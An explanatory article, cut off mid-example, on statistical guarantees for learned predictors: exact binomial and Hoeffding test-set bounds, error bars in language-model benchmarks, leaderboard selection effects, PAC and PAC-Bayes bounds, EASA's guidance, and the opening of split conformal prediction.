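# Conformal prediction, PAC bounds and test-set estimates as guarantees on the errors of learned predictors

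## Risk, held-out data and the binomial bound

A learned predictor is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as a spam filter, a model that names the disease in a scan, or a language model that answers exam questions. Any such rule will make errors on new cases, and there are several methods for bounding how many. The simplest is to count errors on cases kept out of training and use the count to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds come from learning theory, and some of them bound a predictor's error rate using its own training data. Conformal methods instead allow the predictor to return several candidate labels rather than one, and use a threshold set on held-out data to keep the share of wrong outputs near a level the user has chosen.

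The guarantees from these methods hold for finite samples, whether or not the predictor is accurate or its errors are normally distributed. They do assume, in some form, that the cases used in the calculation come from the same source as later cases. The methods also differ in what their probabilities average over, which is easy to miss because all of them are said to give a "guarantee".

### Predictors, losses and risk

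Write X for an input, Y for its correct label and D for the unknown distribution that the pairs (X, Y) come from. A predictor f takes X and returns an output f(X). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad that output is. The commonest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on a new case from D:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error, so a risk of 0.03 means that the predictor gets 3% of new cases wrong in the long run. No one can observe the risk, because D is unknown. But a developer can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a sample of labelled cases. A bound is a claim about how far the empirical risk can be from the risk.

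How well the empirical risk on a sample estimates the true risk depends on how the sample was used. The learning algorithm uses the training set to choose f, and the empirical risk on that set tends to be lower than the true risk because the algorithm chose f for doing well on those cases. A calibration set is a set of labelled cases kept out of training that the developer uses to set a threshold, such as the confidence below which a system hands a case to a human. A test set is used only for measurement. The same 1,000 held-out cases can serve for calibration or for testing, but once a developer has tuned a threshold on them, they no longer provide an independent test of the tuned system. Below, n is the number of held-out cases in either role.

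### Independence and exchangeability

Two cases are independent if learning about one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The usual assumption is that the held-out cases and the new ones are all drawn from D independently. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and leaves it to whoever applies the theory to judge whether it holds. He gives the example of rain forecasting. One day's weather affects the next, so consecutive days fit the assumption poorly, but well-separated days come reasonably close to meeting it.

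Exchangeability is a weaker property. Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. Suppose cards are dealt from a shuffled deck without being put back. Every order of the 52 cards is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, and the tenth card is red with probability 1/2, just as the first is. The draws are not independent, though, because if the first card is red, only 25 of the remaining 51 are red, and the chance that the second is red drops to about 49%.

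*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) shows that exchangeability is enough for the basic conformal guarantee. It is not enough for the binomial bound. Suppose one random case is copied 1,000 times. The sequence is exchangeable because reordering the copies changes nothing, but it carries the information of only one case. A predictor with a risk of 30% has a 70% chance of getting that case right, and therefore every copy. A developer who treated the copies as independent would then report no errors in 1,000 independent cases.

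### One probability or two

A one-level statement guarantees that the probability of a wrong output on the new case is at most α, where α (alpha) is the target level, the error rate the user is willing to accept. This single probability is taken jointly over the held-out data and the new case.

A two-level statement, or PAC guarantee, has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out data, the risk is at most a stated value." The risk is itself a probability about new cases, while the outer probability concerns only the held-out data used to calculate the bound. The failure probability δ (delta) is the largest allowed chance of drawing data for which the stated bound on the risk is false.

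The difference between one-level and two-level statements matters to anyone who runs a procedure once and keeps using the resulting predictor. Suppose a procedure yields a predictor with zero risk on 90% of draws of the data and 50% risk on the other 10%. Its average error probability is 5%, so it satisfies a one-level statement with α = 0.05. But a hospital that gets one of the bad draws will use a predictor with a 50% risk of error for every patient. A two-level statement with a stated risk of 5% and δ = 0.05 is false for this procedure, because the risk exceeds 5% on 10% of draws.

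A high-probability bound on the risk converts into a bound on the averaged error probability with less loss than the reverse. If the risk is at most α except with probability δ, then the averaged error probability is at most α + δ, since the risk cannot exceed 1 even on bad draws. In the other direction, the only tool available in general is Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t). For an averaged error of 5% and δ = 0.05, it bounds the risk by 0.05/0.05 = 1, which is vacuous because the risk is at most 1 anyway.

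The confidence interval of elementary statistics already involves two levels of probability. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, rewrite the standard definition in nested form, where the outer probability is over the n observed trials and the inner one is the chance that the next trial comes up 1. This form also makes clear that the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a true limit over repeated draws of data. Once the data are in, the predictor's risk either lies below the computed limit or does not.

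### The test-set bound

Fix a predictor f with 0-1 loss and risk r, and then draw n independent cases. Each case is an error with probability r regardless of the others, like the toss of a biased coin. The number of errors K therefore follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The larger r is, the smaller this probability becomes, since a bad predictor seldom produces a low count.

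The developer observes k errors but does not know the risk r. To bound r from above, the developer discards every value of r for which Pr(K ≤ k), the probability of k or fewer errors, is below δ. The upper limit U(k) is the largest value that remains. Langford calls this operation binomial tail inversion. The limit is the one-sided version of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

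To see why the limit fails with probability at most δ, suppose the true risk is r and the limit is too low, so that r > U(k). Then the developer discarded r, which means that Pr(K ≤ k) was below δ at the true risk. The observed count was therefore in a lower tail of total probability less than δ, and such counts occur less than a fraction δ of the time. The argument doesn't depend on the value of r, on D or on how f works inside, so the bound holds for every distribution and every predictor. Langford notes that for a sufficiently large true error, the limit fails exactly a fraction δ of the time, so it is about as good as such a bound can be.

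The running example is a predictor that makes 30 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, with δ = 0.05. Its empirical risk is 3%. The probability of 30 or fewer errors would be about 22% if the true risk were 3.5%, and about 6% if it were 4%. That probability falls to 5% at a true risk of about 4.1%, so the exact binomial upper bound on the risk, with 95% confidence, is about 4.1%.

Before computers made the inversion trivial, people used formulas that are looser and easier to write down. The best known comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

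R(f) ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

For the running example the square root is √(2.996/2,000) ≈ 0.039, and the limit is 6.9%. The margin above the observed error rate has grown from about one percentage point to almost four because the square root does not depend on k. An average of coin tosses varies most when the coin is fair, and Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for that case, while the errors of a predictor that is wrong 3% of the time vary much less. For error rates near 50%, the square-root formula is only modestly looser than the exact calculation. With 38 errors in 100 cases and δ = 0.1, Langford gets an interval from 0.26 to 0.50 with the square-root formula and from 0.30 to 0.47 with the exact calculation.

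Hoeffding's inequality is still used because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, not just for errors. For example, it applies to the fraction of tumour pixels that a segmentation model misses, where the binomial distribution does not apply. It also makes it easy to see that halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

### Zero errors

If the predictor makes no errors, only one term of the sum remains, and the limit solves (1 − r)^n = δ. Because (1 − r)^n is at most e^(−rn), the solution is at most ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the risk after n error-free cases is about 3/n. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 error-free cases and about 4.5% after 65.

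Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence requires 3/n to be at most 0.000001. The developer therefore needs about three million independent, correctly labelled cases, and the predictor must make no errors on them. At 99% confidence, the number rises to about 4.6 million. If the predictor makes one error, the 95% limit becomes about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 4.7 million cases. Hoeffding's formula is useless for rates this low because its margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and reaching one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion cases without an error.

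The bound also depends on accurate grading. If the grader misses half of the failures, a test with no recorded failures bounds only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on the true failure rate is twice as high.

A predictor with a true risk of one in a million has about a 37% chance of making no errors on a million independent cases. Whichever bound is used, a test set therefore cannot reliably distinguish that risk from zero unless it contains several million cases. Certifying that failures are this rare from far fewer cases requires an assumption beyond independent draws, for example about the system's structure.

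### Error bars in language-model evaluation

Evaluations of large language models are mostly test-set estimates. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, and the reported accuracy, often the only number given, is one minus the empirical risk under 0-1 loss. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. Evaluations with legal stakes often omit uncertainty too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI hiring systems and found that 21 of 28 reports of results were bare point estimates.

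Researchers who report error bars usually compute them from the normal approximation, as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each at every sample size. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The intervals are least reliable when accuracy is near 0 or 1. If a model answers every question on a 20-question benchmark correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which implies certainty. Langford made the same criticism twenty years earlier about decision trees on standard datasets.

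Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval. Wilson's method also rests on the normal approximation, but it computes the standard error at each candidate risk instead of at the observed rate, so it does not collapse at zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same advice for single pass/fail scores after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. He found bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, overconfident nearly everywhere at that size. Some authors have taken up the practice: *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, gives a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for a model with no failures in 65 responses. (That is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, so it is higher than the one-sided 4.5% above.)

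Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which they describe as too wide in practice. That preference is sensible for comparing models but more doubtful for a safety claim. Their simulation measures coverage averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 1, and an interval can do well on that average while failing too often at particular values. For example, with no errors in 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, Wilson's one-sided upper limit on the risk is 0.27%. A predictor with a true risk of 0.28% makes no errors in 1,000 cases about 6% of the time, and each time the limit is too low, so the failure probability exceeds the nominal 5%. The excess is small, but the exact limit is wider because it keeps the failure probability at or below 5% for every true risk.

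| Method (one-sided, δ = 0.05) | 30 errors in 1,000 | 0 errors in 1,000 | Failure probability at most δ at every true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) | 4.1% | 0.30% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 6.9% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Wilson | 4.0% | 0.27% | No |
| Normal approximation | 3.9% | 0% | No |

With 30 errors, the choice between the exact, Wilson and normal limits hardly matters. It starts to matter as errors become rare, as they tend to be in safety evaluations.

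All of these formulas assume that the questions are drawn independently from some population, but benchmark builders seldom draw them that way. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of the articles, while most of the others relied at least partly on targeted or convenience sampling. Questions also come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may fail on all of them, so the number of passages can matter more than the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard correction for clustering in small simulated benchmarks and found that its intervals still did not achieve their nominal coverage.

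*New Report* (2026), a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a test score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance over the wider population of similar questions. If only the fixed list matters, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the usual standard error is too large. Risk as defined here corresponds to generalized accuracy, for which the usual standard error is valid if the questions can be treated as a random sample from that population.

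Many evaluations use a second language model to judge whether answers are good. An interval computed from the judge's verdicts bounds the rate of answers judged faulty. This may differ from the rate of answers that are actually faulty, and increasing n does not shrink the difference. Arawjo found that a judge can agree well with human raters and still produce misleading results. For several common agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of a false positive finding was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90. He recommends having people label a random subset, using those labels to estimate and correct for the judge's bias, and including the added uncertainty in the interval.

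### Choosing a model on the test set

The derivation assumes a fixed predictor. Langford describes the bound as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. This is the one condition that developers routinely break, by evaluating several models on the same test set and reporting the best one's score.

Suppose 20 models have the same true risk and make their errors independently of one another. Each model's limit is too low with a probability of up to 5%. The model with the fewest errors has the lowest limit, so its limit is too low whenever any of the 20 is, which has a probability of up to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Each limit was calculated correctly, but the selection picked the model whose test cases happened to be most favourable to it.

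The simplest repair is to divide the failure probability δ by the number of candidates M and compute every limit at δ/M. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, M · δ/M = δ. So all M limits, including the selected model's, hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction, and learning theorists call it the union bound. It holds however the models' errors are related, and it raises the limit only modestly. If the 30 errors in 1,000 belong to the best of 20 models, the exact limit rises from 4.1% to about 4.8%, and for the best of 100 to about 5.2%.

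Alternatively, a developer could split the data, choosing a model on 500 cases and testing it on the other 500. If the model made 15 errors in the test, the limit on its error rate would be about 4.6%. This limit needs no correction for the number of models compared, because the developer chose the model before anyone looked at the second half.

Leaderboards do neither, and they rank far more than 20 entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks with 173 models in their snapshot, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, they ranked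 the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the adjustment and by 0.73 after it. Their method corrects an average bias but does not give an upper limit with a stated failure probability, so it complements the corrected bound rather than replacing it.

An outsider who wants to apply the correction may not know M. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release and put forward the best. Bonferroni with M = 27 would be valid but stricter than necessary, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions and so offer fewer chances of a lucky score. In the paper's illustrations, 27 related variants require the same threshold as between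 5 and 19 independent ones. Since neither the number of variants nor their correlation is public, Yang and Chen instead compute how many hidden variants could have been tested before a published lead would lose statistical support. Of 394 claims that one model outranks the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden selection.

The correction holds only if the list of candidates is fixed before the test data are used. If a developer reads the score, changes the model and tests again, the list depends on the test data. M must then include the models that other scores would have led to, as well as those actually tried. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover candidates of this kind. One practical defence is to keep the test data away from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a scheme in July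 2026 with test sets that model developers cannot see. This prevents training on the questions and makes tuning to them harder, but it does not remove luck in the draw of questions. Xu and colleagues also point out that ranking inflates the top score on a private benchmark just as it does on a public one.

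## PAC bounds for a predictor chosen from its training data

Training involves the same kind of selection as picking the best of 20 models on a test set, but from far more candidates. The learning algorithm searches the possible settings of a network's parameters for one that makes few errors on the training cases.

The binomial bound requires a predictor fixed in advance, so it cannot be applied to the training error. Consider a predictor that stores 60,000 training cases with their labels and guesses one of ten labels at random for any other input. It makes no errors on the training set, so the binomial formula would give an upper limit of 3/60,000, or 0.005%, on a risk that is about 90%. The formula is based on the probability that a predictor with a given risk would get all 60,000 cases right by chance, but this predictor got them right because it had stored their labels.

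PAC learning theory supplies bounds that allow for the search. Guedj (2023), in lecture slides, traces the name to Valiant's work of 1984.

### Bounding every candidate at once

Let H be the set of all predictors the algorithm could return, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let |H| be the number of predictors in it. In this section, n is the number of training cases, which are drawn independently from D, and R̂(h) is the training error of predictor h.

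For a single h fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly low training error:

Pr( R(h) > R̂(h) + ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one member of H is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H| · e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

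The inequality holds for all members of H at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks, however it searches. The bound adds only ln|H| to Hoeffding's formula for a fixed predictor. As *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) points out, this term disappears if the network is chosen independently of the sample. A test-set bound is therefore the same bound for a class with one member.

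The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so choosing from a small class raises it only slightly. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers, the best of which has an error rate of 26% on 1,000 cases. At δ = 0.05, the formula limits its risk to 32.2%, compared with 29.9% for a classifier with the same error rate that was fixed in advance.

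Neural networks form much larger classes. A network with one million parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 5.5 million. With 60,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the margin above the training error is √(5,545,180/120,000) ≈ 6.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. A margin below 1 would require about 2.8 million training cases, and a margin of 0.1 would require about 277 million.

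Now suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe any predictor in the class. Then ln|H| is about 693 and the margin is about 0.08, so a predictor with a training error of 3% would have a risk of at most about 11%.

If the chosen predictor makes no training errors, the same argument applied to (1 − r)^n gives the tighter limit (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For the 1,000-bit class this is about 1.2%. It is still more than 200 times the limit from 60,000 error-free test cases, because the 1,000 bits add 693 to a numerator that would otherwise be 3.

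### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If the parameters are real numbers, H is infinite and the finite-class bound gives no guarantee. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis got a bound for infinite classes by counting the distinct patterns of labels that the predictors output on a given set of inputs, instead of the predictors themselves. This helps because many predictors output the same pattern.

Straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side can label three points in all eight possible ways, provided the points do not lie on one line. No set of four points allows all 16 labelings. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way, so for lines it is 3. If a class has VC dimension d, the number of labelings it can produce on n points grows no faster than about n^d, although 2^n labelings are possible. The logarithm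 of this number, which replaces ln|H| in the bound, therefore grows no faster than about d · ln n.

Versions of the resulting bound differ in their constants. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, quotes this margin in its guidance on machine learning:

√( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For lines and 60,000 training cases, it comes to about 0.024. But for neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and once it reaches the number of training cases, the class can fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. By this measure, a network's success on the real labels is then no evidence that it will do well on new cases. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes VC dimension as loose for deep networks.

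### Paying by the bit

The union bound does not require equal shares of the failure probability. A developer can give each predictor h its own share P(h) · δ, as long as the weights P(h) add up to no more than 1 and are fixed before the data are seen. The margin for h then becomes

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

One way to assign the weights is to fix a code in advance, such as the one a file-compression program uses, and set P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the length in bits of the file that describes h. These weights add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/P(h)) is 0.69 · b. The million-parameter network is still allowed, but its margin now depends on the size of its compressed file. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bits, the margin is 0.08 instead of 6.8.

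This version of the bound can distinguish learning from memorising. Storing 60,000 random yes-or-no labels takes about 60,000 bits, and at that length the margin is 0.59, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a network that has memorised them will do better than random guessing. A network that fits real labels may have a much shorter description, and so a smaller margin, because real labels follow regularities that it can exploit.

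The developer must then deploy the network reconstructed from the short file, because rounding the weights changes the predictor and the bound applies to the rounded one.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single predictors to probability distributions over predictors. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior P, before seeing the training data and chooses another, the posterior Q, afterwards. Q could be the distribution obtained by adding small random changes to the trained weights. Despite their Bayesian names, P need not express anyone's beliefs and Q need not follow from Bayes' rule. The bound still holds if the prior is poor, but it will be loose.

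The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = E[ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) ], with h drawn from Q

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors that have low probability under P. If H is finite and Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is the description length of h in the previous bound.

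Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, work mainly with a bound that Catoni published in 2004. For a positive number c chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

E[R(h)] ≤ E[R̂(h)] + c · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) + 1/(8nc)

where both expectations are over h drawn from Q. At the best value of c, the terms after the training error add up to √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This is the finite-class margin with the divergence in place of ln|H|.

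In a small example from the same paper, the class has two predictors and the prior gives each a probability of 1/2. On 500 cases, one predictor makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. The best posterior puts almost all its weight on the first, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. With c = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk is 6.2%. Most of this comes from using a Hoeffding-type formula, which is loose at low error rates, and very little comes from having had a choice of predictors. The exact binomial limit, corrected for two candidates, would be about 0.7%.

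Random changes to the weights help for the same reason that rounding does. If a network performs equally well after small changes to its weights, the developer does not need to specify them precisely, and a wide posterior Q has a smaller divergence from the prior. But the bound then applies to the average risk of networks drawn from Q, while users generally want to know about the one network they will run. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) treats this mismatch as one of the main problems with the method.

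Dziugaite and Roy made PAC-Bayes popular in 2017 by searching for the posterior that minimised the bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they obtained a non-vacuous bound for a randomised three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Alquier calls the result remarkable, though he says the bound is not yet really tight.

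### Bounds for language models

Language models have billions of parameters, so a bound is useful only if its complexity term covers much less than the full set of weights. One solution is to treat a published base model as fixed and count only the changes made in later training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion parameters. In the training method it studies, the model generates answers and a program checks them, for instance by running unit tests on code.

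They first trained a teacher model with a conventional adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen base model. They then trained a student model to imitate the teacher, using an adapter that builds its weight changes from a few trainable numbers and fixed random matrices, and rounded each trainable number to one of five values. Only the student's final file counts towards the bound, so the teacher could be as complex as they liked. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its weight changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

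A language model also picks its words at random, which the standard bounds do not cover. Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers behind each choice as another input, so the answer became a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the weights. They then averaged over 64 answers per question, enough to make the uncertainty from this randomness negligible.

The training sets contained about 456,000 mathematics questions, 505,000 programming tasks, 439,000 general-knowledge questions and 2.5 million requests to be translated into database queries. The bound applies to the student's expected accuracy on a new question from the same source, at δ = 0.05. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. Even the smallest conventional adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every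 level of rounding.

These are strong results for training-data bounds, but they assume that the base model was fixed independently of the training questions, which is hard to check. Some of the questions come from older public collections such as MMLU, and if the base model was trained on them, the data are not a fresh sample for that model. Zhu and colleagues also note that no one has shown that much larger models can be compressed as much as necessary without losing accuracy.

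Bounds on how well a language model predicts text are further from its measured performance. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss in bits. Such a bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing uniformly from the vocabulary, and even a non-vacuous bound can be of little practical use. With 200,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words), from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The measured loss corresponds to about 165. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. With only 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound was vacuous, at 20.11 bits.

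*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that an earlier bound for a larger model, a 2024 result for Llama 2, applies to versions with weights rounded to 2 bits and may not hold for the original model.

Prompts are much easier to bound, because they are short. If a developer keeps the model fixed and searches only for a 20-token instruction from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ln|H| is about 230. The margin is about 0.34 with 1,000 labelled cases, but 1.08 with 100, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses small samples with more informative priors. If the prior were a language model that encoded the chosen prompt at 4 bits per token, the margin with 100 cases would fall to 0.54. That is still too wide for most uses, but the reduction requires no extra data.

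Researchers have also improved the inequalities. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives two bounds that are tighter than their direct predecessors everywhere, but an older bound remained significantly tighter than both at larger training errors. Better inequalities cannot tighten the bound much for a network whose divergence from the prior is large, so most of the progress has to come from priors and compression.

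### Comparison with a test set

A training-data bound lets developers use all their labelled cases for training. Developers typically reserve 10–35% of their data for testing, according to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, which is a serious loss if labels are scarce. The bound also holds simultaneously for every predictor in the class H, so a developer can look at the results, switch to another member of H and compute its bound without collecting new data. A test-set bound allows this only among candidates fixed before the test.

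The theory also offers an explanation of why learning works. If the number of training cases is large compared with the length of a predictor's description, a close fit to the data is unlikely to be a coincidence. Test-set bounds don't explain this because they treat the predictor as a black box.

As certificates, however, training-data bounds usually lose. The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks have often relied on a prior learned from part of the training data, with the bound computed on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues asked what would happen if the developer stopped after learning the prior and used the remaining cases as an ordinary test set. They recalculated 14 published results at 96.5% confidence, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13. Five of the comparisons are:

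| Dataset | Cases in test-set bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Observed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR, 15-layer network | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

Electricity is the one exception. The test-set figures do not even use the exact binomial calculation, which would make them slightly tighter.

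Part of the gap remains even when the posterior equals the prior and the bound therefore includes no penalty for learning from the data. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compares one of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds in this case with the Chernoff bound, a slightly loose approximation to the exact binomial limit. The PAC-Bayes bound differs only by an extra term of ln(2√n)/n. For 30 errors in 1,000 cases at δ = 0.05, the exact limit is 4.1%, the Chernoff limit 4.5% and the PAC-Bayes limit 5.5%. The paper also tested bounds and learning algorithms tuned to a family of small tasks. With this tuning, PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff bound but not with the exact binomial bound.

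The same comparison can be made for the language-model results, where Zhu and colleagues measured the student's accuracy on 4,096 of its training questions. Holding out that many questions instead would have used less than 1% of even their smallest dataset and given a Hoeffding margin of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with the 6 to 11 they report. They could also have tested the more accurate teacher, without compression. When hundreds of thousands of labelled cases are available, saving test data is not a good reason to prefer the training-data bound.

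Picard-Weibel and colleagues also dispute the claim that PAC-Bayes bounds explain learning. They prove that for most of these bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how much probability the prior gives to each level of training error. To guarantee an error rate of 1.5% from 60,000 cases with Catoni's bound, the prior must give a probability of more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) to predictors with less than 1.65% training error. Even an optimistic prior, under which the MNIST digits are already sorted perfectly into 20 clusters and only each cluster's label is guessed, gives such predictors a probability of only 1.9 × 10^(−20).

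On this view, a good bound confirms that the prior favoured good predictors but does not explain why. If the prior came from training on half the data, there is no explanation at all, because the success of that training is what needed explaining. The objection is weaker against compression bounds with a prior fixed in advance, because a preference for short descriptions is at least a substantive hypothesis about which networks generalise. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that such bounds have been tight, but credit this to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes theory.

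### What EASA asks for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has asked for such bounds by name. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under its objectives, an applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" and should verify them on the test data. EASA defines a bound as a statement that, with probability above 1 − δ over the possible datasets, the gap between the error in development and the error in operation stays below a stated tolerance.

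The paper leaves the choice of method open. It gives VC bounds as an example and mentions model compression as a way to strengthen them, but concludes that for large models such as neural networks, the resulting bounds are often too large unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. Applicants may be able to use sharper versions in future. For now, EASA points them to bounds computed in the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data. A neural-network developer is therefore likely to meet the objective with a test-set bound. Checking that bound on the same test cases would add nothing, so the developer would need new ones to meet the second objective.

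Other parts of the guidance help ensure that the conditions for these bounds hold. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. EASA warns that changing the data or the learning process after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Applicants must also document any rounding or pruning of the model that could affect its behaviour. This matters for compression bounds because they cover only the compressed version.

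Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive requirements. Formal rules are in preparation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation on the agency's first regulatory proposal for AI, which EASA describes as detailed specifications responding to the EU's AI Act. In 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. Comments on it are due by 12 August.

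## Split conformal prediction and marginal coverage

Test-set and PAC bounds put an upper limit on the error rate of a given predictor. If that limit is too high for a hospital, the hospital has to find a better predictor. With conformal prediction, the hospital chooses the error rate first. The predictor then returns a set of candidate labels, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", large enough that such sets omit the true label at no more than the chosen rate.

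Write C(x) for the set returned for input x, and number the new case n + 1. For a target level α, the guarantee is

Pr( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α

This property is called marginal coverage. It is a one-level statement because the probability averages over both the calibration set and the new case. The coverage for a particular calibration set can be higher or lower.

### The algorithm

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, has four steps:

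1. Train a model on the training set and choose a score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse label y fits the model's prediction for input x.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score of rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score does not exceed q.

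If the model gives each label a probability, a simple score is 1 minus that probability. Suppose the scores of nine calibration cases are

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.40, 0.58, 0.83

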